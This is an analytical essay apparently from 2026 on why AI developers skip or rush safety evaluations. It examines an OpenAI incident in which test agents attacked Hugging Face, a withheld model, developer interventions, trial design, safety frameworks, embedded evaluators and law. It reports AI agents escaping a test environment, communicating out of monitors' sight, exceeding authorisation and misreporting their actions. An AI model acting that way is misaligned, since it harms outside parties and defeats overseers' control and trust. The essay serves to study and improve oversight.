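Two models were involved in the damage at Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The prototype did most of the damage. It had no launch date, so the executives' reported answer cannot directly explain why OpenAI tested it without better precautions.

The answer could still have mattered indirectly if OpenAI used the same systems to test prototypes and future products, because a decision not to improve monitoring for the products would have left the prototypes unwatched too. Shared systems seem likely, since both models took part in the same evaluation, but this is an inference. The published accounts also don't link the employees' emails to ExploitGym, or show that the on-call staff were thinking about a launch when they let the test continue on 27 June.

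### Launching first and repairing later

David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, thinks the problem is much wider than one test. He resigned in the week before The Atlantic published his essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", on 3 October. He had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft the company's safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). That averages one launch every three and a half months.

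In the essay, Robinson wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and takes less care than he thinks it should. He objected in particular to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. He wrote that this approach begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise" (quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*). He wanted companies to learn from fields such as nuclear power and aviation, and to develop new science before building much more capable systems.

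There is a reasonable case for iterative deployment, because millions of users will find faults that six clinicians would never think of, and a company can repair many of them in an afternoon. The approach fails when the harm is severe or spreads before anyone can respond. OpenAI seems to have taken much the same approach to its internal tests in early July, when it repaired the compromised software over two days and resumed testing on the third. The next failure in those tests could harm people outside the company even if they weren't using a product.

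Robinson's job gave him a close view of what OpenAI reported about each launch, but not necessarily of every decision about testing. He was also a critic who had just resigned, and his published complaints are about care and culture in general rather than a particular dropped evaluation. He said he should have stayed to fight for change but found that next to impossible at the pace the company was moving, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and by October it could point to examples of both.

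### Capability, opportunity and motivation at OpenAI

In the table, "documented" means OpenAI has acknowledged something, "alleged" means employees or critics have claimed it, and "inferred" means it would explain the known facts but no direct evidence supports it.

| Component | Possible cause of the neglected precautions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | On-call staff connected the June alert to the evaluation but saw no need to stop it. | Documented |
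| Capability | They did not understand how much damage the agents could do. | Inferred |
| Opportunity | OpenAI had focused its monitoring of models' written reasoning on internal coding, not on research such as these tests. | Documented |
| Opportunity | Leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the warning signs when they dealt with the July outage. | Documented |
| Opportunity | Staff were unsure who could stop an evaluation. | Inferred from OpenAI's plan to clarify who decides |
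| Motivation | Executives put release dates ahead of better monitoring. | Alleged by two employees |
| Motivation | The company's culture favours launching quickly and repairing later. | Alleged by Robinson |
| Motivation | Competition made executives hurry. | Inferred, though an outside security specialist made a similar claim |

Lack of technical skill is a poor explanation for the missing monitoring, because OpenAI was already monitoring models that wrote code for its own staff. OpenAI estimates the expanded system it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too generous, because OpenAI made it after learning what to look for, but the company evidently had much of the expertise it needed. Skill may have mattered more on 27 June, when the on-call staff had to judge something unfamiliar. OpenAI says such behaviour does not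 always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams.

Better-informed leaders might have acted sooner. One team had seen agents misbehaving in May, and other staff investigated the alert in June. But in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the agents' improvised communications or understand their significance. Although the company tolerated one irregularity after another, poor communication between teams fits these leaders' role better than normalisation of deviance does, because people can only get used to a breach they know about.

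Opportunity looks like the best-supported cause in the table partly because OpenAI wrote most of the documentation. A company can more easily admit that information failed to reach its leaders than that they heard a warning and put the launch date first. OpenAI's report also focuses on technical lessons, and the company says it is reviewing its processes separately.

An outside investigation did little to correct the imbalance. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Three investigators worked at OpenAI over a total of six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They reported that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond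 what they had noted. But the period they studied began on the day testing resumed, after the sightings in May, the alert in June and the employees' emails. They studied the agents' behaviour, so we might not have learned why people let the tests continue even if the period had been longer.

*OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), a news item from the security advisory firm IANS, likewise points to gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. The firm's experts thought OpenAI's report left open which standards and controls the whole industry should adopt.

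### Would better monitoring have seemed worthwhile?

Knowing that the agents attacked another company makes the executives' reported answer look worse than it may have looked at the time. Suppose better monitoring would have delayed a launch by two weeks, costing OpenAI $20 million, and a breach would have cost it $500 million. If the monitoring were certain to prevent the breach, it would have been worth paying for if the chance of a breach was above 4 per cent.

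OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack. Months earlier, an executive might honestly have put the chance of such an attack below 4 per cent. The sightings in May should have raised that estimate, but only for people who heard about them. The calculation also leaves out the harm to Hugging Face.

### The ignored warning and the withheld release

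GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. The model sometimes went beyond what a user had authorised and did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was less likely to give up on a difficult task, but that OpenAI had trouble making it persistent while keeping it within its limits.

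OpenAI changed its plan after researchers tested a model and got bad results. This is at least one good counterexample for engineers who suspect that nobody acts on evaluations. It is harder to say why OpenAI acted on these results but not on the employees' warning, because the two decisions differed in several ways.

The people who gave the earlier warning had no power to add monitoring themselves. Employees said Stuckey and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, though the article does not say that either answered the emails. In September the head of safety systems publicly explained the decision. That suggests the safety staff had influence, but the press accounts don't establish who made the final choice or whether Jain could have stopped the launch alone.

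The evidence was also stronger in September. The two employees were worried about what might happen if nobody watched the models closely, while the researchers could compare a new model's results with the previous model's. An executive can dismiss a worry more easily than a bad score. But without monitoring, it is hard to collect evidence that monitoring is needed, so a company that demands such evidence first may wait until something goes wrong.

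When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up an October launch and announced the decision the day before its developer conference. But customers already had GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI plans to keep refining the underlying model for possible use in later versions, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI may therefore recover some of what it spent. Better monitoring earlier in the year might have delayed several models, and nobody could have demonstrated the benefit. OpenAI has not published the cost of either delay, so it is unclear which would have been more expensive.

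The difference in public scrutiny was much larger. The employees wrote privately, so executives could ignore them without anyone outside noticing. By late September, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, other states had asked the company to preserve documents, and OpenAI had just disclosed another escape. Releasing a model more deceptive than its predecessor would have been very hard to defend. OpenAI normally publishes a safety report with a major launch, so the bad results would probably have become public.

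The change may have a simpler explanation than scrutiny. Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Perhaps the company had always been stricter about products than about internal tests, and would have withheld the same model a year earlier. The complaints in 2025 that it gave testers only days are some evidence against this, but they were about the time for testing rather than a decision to ignore bad results.

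Independent academics mostly welcomed the decision to halt the rollout. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but that the public information did not show how likely it was to cause harm. Outsiders can't tell from this one decision how bad the results have to be before OpenAI cancels a launch.

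### One company and one breach

Investigators examined this case because it went badly. Other teams may have run equally unguarded tests without incident, and OpenAI may have acted promptly on other warnings that nobody leaked. We therefore can't tell how often its executives reject requests for better precautions, or how much a deadline raises the chance of rejection.

Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their models left test environments and attacked outside systems. These incidents make it less likely that OpenAI's culture is the whole explanation, but they don't show whether the other companies were hurrying. METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. One of the questions METR proposes is what "motives" drove the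 agents' behaviour.

An investigation of the people involved would need different evidence. Investigators could compare employees' emails with the launch schedule and ask the on-call staff what they thought would happen if they stopped the evaluation on 27 June. They could also check how OpenAI handled similar alerts in projects with no launch approaching. If staff let tests continue after those alerts too, the deadline probably wasn't the main cause.

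## Which interventions on developers and teams have been tested?

A company that knows why its teams skip tests can try to change their knowledge, tools or working conditions. For example, the company behind the chat assistant could give its engineers a tool that lists possible harms, but this will make the assistant safer only if someone acts on the results of the tests it prompts. The engineers might like the tool but learn nothing from it. They might notice a risk they had missed, such as bad advice about overdoses, but have no time to test for it. Or they might run the test and launch the assistant unchanged.

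A study of such a tool could measure whether people like it, notice more problems, run more evaluations or release safer systems. Most available research on AI developers covers the first two outcomes, which are much easier to measure.

### Datasheets

In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Karen Boyd (2020) tested whether a datasheet helps engineers notice ethical problems. A datasheet explains where a dataset came from, what it contains and what people should use it for. Boyd's test may be one of the two controlled experiments among the 161 studies in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. The review does not identify the two experiments, but it cites an article by Boyd with almost the same title as her dissertation chapter on the test.

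Boyd recruited 23 people who worked with machine learning or were studying it, eight of them students, and gave each a $40 gift card for an hour-long session in July 2020. In the invented task they all received, a chain of jewellery shops wanted software to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour on camera. Participants were given 171 photographs of faces, in which she had deliberately included too many men (71 per cent) and white people (89 per cent). She gave 11 randomly chosen participants a datasheet.

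Participants spent about 25 minutes planning their approach while thinking aloud. Boyd then asked increasingly direct questions, ending with whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

| When participants first mentioned an ethical issue | With a datasheet (11 people) | Without a datasheet (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the ethics question | 1 | 3 |
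| In answer to the ethics question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The datasheet may have helped, but the groups were very small. Seven of the 11 people who had the datasheet raised an issue, against four of the 12 who did not have it. If the datasheet had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about 22 per cent of the time. Only four of the seven were reading the datasheet when they first raised an issue. The datasheet stated that the photographs came from a source dominated by white men, yet Boyd lists five unprompted mentions of biased data in the group that had it and four in the other group.

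By the end of the interview, everyone without a datasheet had named an ethical issue. The only person who hadn't named one had a datasheet but hadn't read it. A direct question therefore seems to have prompted people to name ethical issues at least as well as the datasheet did, although the question came last and made it obvious what Boyd was interested in.

Participants who noticed the same risk could still disagree about what to do. One worried that calling the police on an innocent shopper could cost a life, while another thought missing a thief would be worse than a false alarm. The first would presumably want much more testing for false alarms than the second. A third participant read the whole datasheet but jokingly dismissed much of it as irrelevant to the task. A fourth was reassured that a datasheet existed, because it suggested somebody had already discussed the concerns. That participant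 still went on to read it critically, but a busier engineer might not have.

The experiment measured noticing under easy conditions, with no launch date to meet, no manager to persuade and no evaluation to run. Boyd also gave participants a carefully completed datasheet, which somebody in a company would have to write. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger and colleagues asked 14 practitioners at one large technology company to answer questions from a datasheet. According to Deng and colleagues, the study found that practitioners' documentation was often piecemeal and had little connection to goals such as fairness. An engineer who fills in a datasheet without thinking about harm may leave out the facts that would have alerted a colleague.

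### Checklists, built-in tools and training

Research on checklists has mostly been about designing them. In 2020, Madaio and colleagues worked with practitioners to create an AI fairness checklist that prompts teams to consider possible harms early in a project and weigh them against the benefits. But Martelaro and colleagues point out that it gives no explicit method for imagining harms. Teams that don't know how to do this would still need help, though the checklist would probably benefit those that had only forgotten to discuss harms.

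Deng and colleagues report that practitioners at first rarely used fairness checklists in their daily work. In a later study, published in 2024, Madaio and colleagues found that data scientists and product managers were adapting the checklist items and fitting them into their existing tools. Evidence that people used the checklists is more informative than praise for them, but without a comparison group, we can't tell whether these teams ran more tests than they would have otherwise.

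The evidence for other tools is similar. In one study, practitioners said that Google's guidebook for designing AI products had helped them find risks to customers that they had overlooked, though an ordinary team meeting might have revealed the same risks. In another, developers and compliance specialists helped design a template for assessing an AI system's impact, and praised it for being practical and meeting legal requirements. Ten industry practitioners helped design Farsight, a tool that suggests possible harms while someone is prototyping with a language model. In a separate user test, which also measured noticing, people were better at identifying harms after using Farsight.

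Design studies are still worth doing, because a tool that developers can't fit into their work won't lead to more testing. One of Martelaro and colleagues' interviewees had this problem with a method that was too complicated for the team's schedule. However, Deng and colleagues note that academics often evaluate their tools away from the constraints of real development. Engineers close to a launch may abandon a tool that volunteers liked in a study.

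Tools that run a test automatically, instead of suggesting one, could save a lot of time. Practitioners praise fairness toolkits because they once had to program every measurement themselves. But in a 2020 study, data scientists relied too heavily on charts they did not fully understand and explained away a model's suspicious behaviour. A tool that produces such charts could increase the number of completed evaluations while making releases more dangerous, because the charts would reassure a manager who might have worried about a missing test.

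Many of the reviewed papers recommend training to fill gaps in practitioners' knowledge, but a gap isn't evidence that a particular course would fill it. Martelaro and colleagues describe students who learned fault tree analysis and then apparently never used it, which is a reason for caution. To test a course properly, researchers would have to check several months later whether the people who took it were finishing more evaluations than similar people who hadn't, because a quiz on the last day would measure only what they remembered.

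### Telling developers what to do

Experiments in software security come closer to measuring what developers do. In a study published in 2018, Alena Naiakshina and colleagues asked 40 computer science students to program user registration for a website. They told half of the students to store passwords securely and said nothing about security to the rest. Fourteen of the 20 students who were told to store passwords securely attempted a secure solution, compared with two of the other 20.

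The students knew they were in a study, and some said they would have protected the passwords if they had been working for a company. The researchers therefore hired freelance developers for a similar job, and the freelancers also often neglected security unless the client asked for it.

One explicit instruction had a very large effect, and Boyd's experiment hints at something similar, because every participant without a datasheet could name an ethical issue when asked. Some safety evaluations may be missing simply because nobody told the engineers to run them. A company could fix that cheaply by naming the required tests at the start of a project and reminding the team when each is due.

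An instruction to run a safety evaluation may have a smaller effect, however. Secure password storage has well-established methods and takes a competent programmer little extra time. A test of how a chatbot treats distressed users could take weeks, and clinicians might disagree about what counts as harm. The students also had no reason to think anyone would object to secure passwords. An engineer who is told in writing to test the chatbot, and then hears the vice president say that the launch can't be delayed, will probably follow the vice president, who decides her bonus.

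Reminders have the same limitation. They could help engineers who mean to book the clinicians or request access to the model but forget until it is too late. The vice president hasn't forgotten the test, though, and may just start deleting weekly reminders about it.

### An experiment with simulated testers

Instructions might also affect how much a test finds. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment on this, but all the red teamers were language models, so the experiment can't show how human testers respond to different instructions.

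The researchers took the instructions from five real exercises with human testers, run by organisations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each text to focus on physical, psychological or autonomy-related harm, in low, medium or high detail. For physical harm, the most detailed version asked for a step-by-step method for making the poison ricin. An attacking model generated 100 attacks from each of the 45 resulting sets of instructions and tried them on five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks.

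The attacks succeeded more often when the instructions were very general or very specific about the harm than when they were in between. Short and long instructions both worked better than medium-length ones. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions contained examples, and less often when they defined harm explicitly. But Feffer and colleagues did not vary length, examples and definitions separately. These features came from the five original texts, so something else about the texts could explain the differences.

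Human testers might well react differently. A clinician could lose patience with a long document or ignore the examples because she remembers a real patient who worried her more. The head of safety could easily test this by giving one version of the instructions to three of her six clinicians and the other version to the rest, though with so few people she would notice only a very large difference.

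The experiment also provides no evidence on testing time, because Feffer and colleagues kept resource limits fixed in their simulations. Time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks among the 228 earlier exercises and methods they reviewed.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Suppose a company makes 20 releases, each with one planned safety test, and its teams finish 12 of the tests in time. They miss two of the other eight because the engineers don't know how to build them, and four because the final model arrives too late. For the last two, the testers are ready to start, but the vice president launches without waiting for them.

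Perfect training would add two completed tests and raise the completion rate to 70 per cent. Protected testing time, a fixed period that nobody can use for other work, would add four and raise it to 80 per cent. Neither would restore the two tests that the vice president overruled, unless the company also stopped him from launching during the protected period.

Training can make up for a little lost time. Engineers who once needed a week to set up a test might learn to do it in three days. But if six clinicians plan to hold 400 conversations over 15 working days and lose a week, they will finish only about 267, however well the engineers are trained. Training might also help an engineer explain to the vice president what a shorter test would miss, but her explanation won't help if he already understands the risk and prefers to launch.

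| Intervention | Problem it could solve | Problem it would leave | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Engineers overlook a fault in the data | They have no time to test for its effects | Noticing, in Boyd's small experiment |
| Checklist | The team forgets a step | The manager ignores unfinished items | Reported use, without a comparison group |
| Training | Engineers don't know how to run a test | The model arrives late | Mainly reports that practitioners need training |
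| Built-in testing tool | Setting up a test takes too long | Nobody acts on the result | Mainly usefulness and reported use |
| Explicit instruction or reminder | Engineers don't realise that a test is expected, or forget it | The manager has decided against the test | Attempts at secure programming, in the password experiment |
| Protected testing time | Late building work uses up the testing period | Engineers lack the skill to use the time | No measurement in the studies described here |

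Rewards could address motivation, but they need careful design. One of Martelaro and colleagues' interviewees described a former employer that encouraged staff to report potential failures and paid a bonus if a reported failure later occurred. An employee whose colleagues fixed the fault in time would apparently have received nothing, so the scheme rewarded predicting failures rather than preventing them. Performance targets look more promising. Deng and colleagues describe two recent studies in which some practitioners' targets had come to include good documentation of continuing model evaluation. This seems to have motivated them to keep doing the work, though writing up an evaluation is easier than delaying a launch to finish one.

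Some safety evaluations fall short for more than one reason. If engineers lack the skill to build a test and also receive the model too late, neither training nor extra time will be enough on its own. A trial of training alone might find no effect, and the company might wrongly conclude that training was useless. Deng and colleagues recommend studying how interventions work in combination, which would avoid this mistake but require a larger trial.

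### How large would a trial need to be?

A trial could directly measure whether teams complete evaluations. Researchers would recruit teams that release AI products and randomly assign each one either to get protected testing time or to carry on as usual. Before each release, someone outside the team would record which test the team had to run, so that nobody could improve the results by choosing an easier one. The researchers would then check whether the team finished that test before the release decision.

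Suppose teams normally finish the test for 60 per cent of releases, and the researchers hope to raise that to 80 per cent. They want 80 per cent power, which means an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. They also work at the 5 per cent significance level, which means that if protected time makes no difference, they have only a 5 per cent chance of wrongly reporting that it does. If every release were independent, the number needed in each arm would be

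*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 79

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last bracket is the size of the hoped-for improvement. Because the formula squares the improvement, halving the improvement roughly quadruples the number of releases needed.

Releases from the same team are not independent, because a careful or impatient manager may affect how many tests the team finishes for each one. The intraclass correlation measures how alike the results within a team are. It is 0 when releases from the same team are no more alike than releases from different teams, and 1 when every release from a team has the same result. At 1, a researcher learns nothing more by studying five releases from a team instead of one.

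If each team contributes five releases and the correlation is 0.3, the researchers must multiply the sample by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3, or 2.2. They then need about 173 releases per arm, or 35 teams in each arm and 70 in total. The 0.3 is an assumption. If the true correlation were 0.1, 22 teams per arm would be enough, so a small pilot study to estimate the correlation could save a lot of work.

Detecting smaller improvements takes far larger trials. To detect the rise from 60 to 70 per cent that perfect training achieved in the earlier example, the researchers would need about 156 teams per arm. Measuring whether releases became safer would be harder still, because serious failures are rarer than unfinished tests. If 10 per cent of releases caused a serious failure and the intervention reduced this to 8 per cent, the researchers would need about 3,200 releases per arm, even if every release were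 independent.

### Why the leading laboratories can't supply the trial

There are too few leading laboratories to run this trial on whole companies. The whistleblower survey planned by AIWI and Coventry University covers six. David Robinson oversaw safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches in three and a half years. If all six laboratories released models at that rate, they would need about 17 years to produce 350 releases. By then the technology and the staff would have changed, and probably the companies too.

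Even waiting that long wouldn't be enough. If releases from the same laboratory have a correlation of 0.3, six laboratories can provide no more information than 20 independent releases (6 divided by 0.3), however many models they launch, and the trial needs about 158. With only three laboratories in each arm, other differences between them, such as one unusually cautious chief executive, could also decide the result.

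Researchers could instead randomise teams within a laboratory, but those teams may share executives, testers, computing power and launch dates. If one team's protected time delays a joint launch by two weeks, the other teams also get two more weeks, and the difference between the trial's arms shrinks.

Large software companies have enough teams for a proper trial, and some of the results might apply to AI laboratories. A finding that engineers use protected time for testing would probably apply more widely than one about a particular fairness tool. But a trial at a bank's software supplier can't show whether a laboratory's executives would keep that time protected when a rival was about to launch.

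A single laboratory could also learn something by randomly choosing half of the planned tests before each release and reserving testers and computing power for them. This would produce results much faster, because one release may involve 20 tests. But the laboratory would have to add those resources instead of taking them from the other half. Suppose it normally finishes 12 of 20 tests. If it moves staff from the other ten tests to the chosen ten, it might finish nine of the chosen tests and three of the others. The trial would appear to show that reserving resources triples the completion rate, although the laboratory would still have finished only 12 tests.

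## Do company commitments and laws make evaluations happen?

Training and extra time don't help if a vice president can launch without the test. A company commitment or a law could forbid that. AI companies now work under many such rules, but there is very little evidence that any of them has led a company to test more or earlier.

### How a rule could work, and how it could fail

Suppose the company behind the chat assistant adopts a rule in January that no new version goes out until the head of safety has signed a report on 400 conversations between clinicians and that version. The vice president agrees easily because he has no launch date to protect yet. By May he wants to cut the test, but he would have to break a written rule or ask the board to change it. The rule also makes it clear whose signature is missing. An engineer whose boss tells her to release the assistant early can point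 to the rule instead of arguing with him about risk. If the board hears of every breach, the vice president has something to lose by skipping the test even if the assistant turns out to be harmless.

Small changes in the rule's wording would undo most of this. If it requires only "appropriate testing", 60 conversations will be enough to comply. If it exempts urgent launches, companies will call most launches urgent. If nobody outside the product division sees the test logs, the head of safety may come under pressure to sign a report based on one afternoon's work. If the rule mentions only conversations with distressed users, nobody will have a reason to test the memory feature that the engineers added in April.

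### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have safety frameworks for catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. The early versions set numerical triggers for testing. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. Anthropic's first policy called for them after a fourfold increase or three months. Google DeepMind said in 2024 that it aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of further training.

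OpenAI and Google DeepMind left the numbers that set when to test a model out of the 2025 versions of their safety frameworks, and Anthropic had already lengthened its testing interval from three months to six. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had some reason to drop the numbers, because a model can improve a lot through methods that a measure of computing power doesn't capture. But Anthropic had a fixed interval to miss when it tested three days late in 2024, and without one, outsiders can't tell when a test is late.

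| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (2025) | Anthropic (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When testing is due | Before release of a frontier model, or of an update that makes one much more capable | Regularly, to give early warning of dangerous capabilities | For a system card with each model, with a broader risk report every three to six months |
| After a worrying result | Safeguards before release, and during development at the highest risk level | A written case, before release, that the risk is acceptable | A published account of the risks and safeguards, with a pause only in limited circumstances |
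| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies | Company leaders |
| Role of competitors | A rival's risky release may justify lower requirements | Security measures are worth less if rivals don't adopt them | No promise to pause without a significant lead |

None of the three frameworks gives an outsider the power to stop a release. OpenAI's nonprofit parent comes closest, because it kept control over safety decisions under agreements with state attorneys general. In an advocacy report, Not For Private Gain (2026) describes early signs that the nonprofit isn't exercising the oversight intended under those agreements, and may lack the staff and access to do so. It also acknowledges that much of the relevant information is not public.

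Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment, and to stay more protective than the other developer. The reasoning is that withholding a dangerous capability prevents less harm once it is available elsewhere. That can be true, but the clause also lets the least careful company influence everyone else's precautions, much as the race models would predict. It is also a poor excuse for skipping a test, because OpenAI can't know whether its model adds to the danger from a rival's without evaluating its own.

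In 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.

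Like the worry about Chinese rivals, this is a serious argument against long pauses but a weak one against three-week tests. The revision matters for testing mainly because a bad result may now lead only to a paragraph in a risk report, which gives engineers less reason to run the test carefully. (It also gives their managers less reason to fear the result.)

Frameworks that focus on release can also miss the period before it. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that models in use inside the laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Judging from recent incidents, he thought the laboratories' published evaluations may not represent how staff use the models. OpenAI said in August that it would rewrite its rules after the Hugging Face breach, so the 2025 wording may change.

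### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the accord is voluntary and encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator".

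Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing the redacted content.

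OpenAI signed its agreements a month later. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company said they also supported its commitments under the accord. The arrangements vary a good deal.

| Evaluator and company | Work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, with six staff inside the company | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
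| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months on whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI chooses which staff the team can talk to |
| METR at OpenAI | Looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
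| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks reviewing internal alignment evaluations | Pre-approved models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysing models' internal workings during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Critics think OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

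Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of a research team, and can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) These criticisms are fair, but independence is a matter of degree. METR sets its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly what limited its work, which it calls "meta-transparency" in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

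According to terms quoted by Zvi, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The confirmation requirement matters particularly for skipped tests. Apollo might find a log of a test that stopped on day four, but perhaps only the engineer who ran it could explain that her manager told her to move on. Apollo could then publish her explanation only if OpenAI confirmed this unflattering account of its own manager.

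That engineer might not say anything. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote in a public post reported by CNBC that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account. Whoever is right, an employee who watched this happen could reasonably decide not to approach Apollo's team.

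Evaluators' financial ties to AI companies are another weak point. METR takes no payment for risk assessments but accepts free access to models from the companies it assesses. Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies already had a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratory they assess. An evaluator with a large consulting contract has more to lose from a harsh report than one that would lose only access to models.

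By late November, both companies had carried out part of what they promised. Anthropic had given one evaluator wide access and others much less. OpenAI had signed contracts, but Apollo's four months run until about March 2027, so it is too early to judge the results. None of the announced projects is meant to compare the evaluations a company planned with those it finished. Transluce's project comes closest, because it will examine how good OpenAI's alignment evaluations are and whether they cover enough.

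Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. A company could give evaluators every document they want and still launch on the planned day without acting on their findings.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes the most direct legal duty to evaluate models. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and document that testing. They must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These duties took effect in August 2025, and under the Act's original timetable the European Commission could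 fine companies for breaches from August 2026.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Companies that sign it agree to write a safety framework, test models throughout development and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model when they release it. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search and find nobody qualified. Testing teams should get adequate time and access. A company in a hurry might interpret "adequate" loosely, but the AI Office can ask it to justify that interpretation.

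American states have relied more on disclosure. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish information about their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. If a company fails to report or makes false statements, the state will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the state can't yet have penalised anyone under it for a rushed test. A similar California law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it.

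A fine has to be large to deter a company that is unlikely to be caught. If launching three weeks early is worth $3 million to a company, and a regulator has a 10 per cent chance of discovering that it skipped a required test, the fine would have to exceed $30 million to make skipping unprofitable on average. A $1 million fine has an expected cost of only $100,000, and it wouldn't deter this company even if discovery were certain. The EU's maximum for developers of general-purpose models is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, or an expected cost of €60 million at the same 10 per cent chance of discovery. The European Commission might impose far less, and a company may fear a public finding against it more than either fine.

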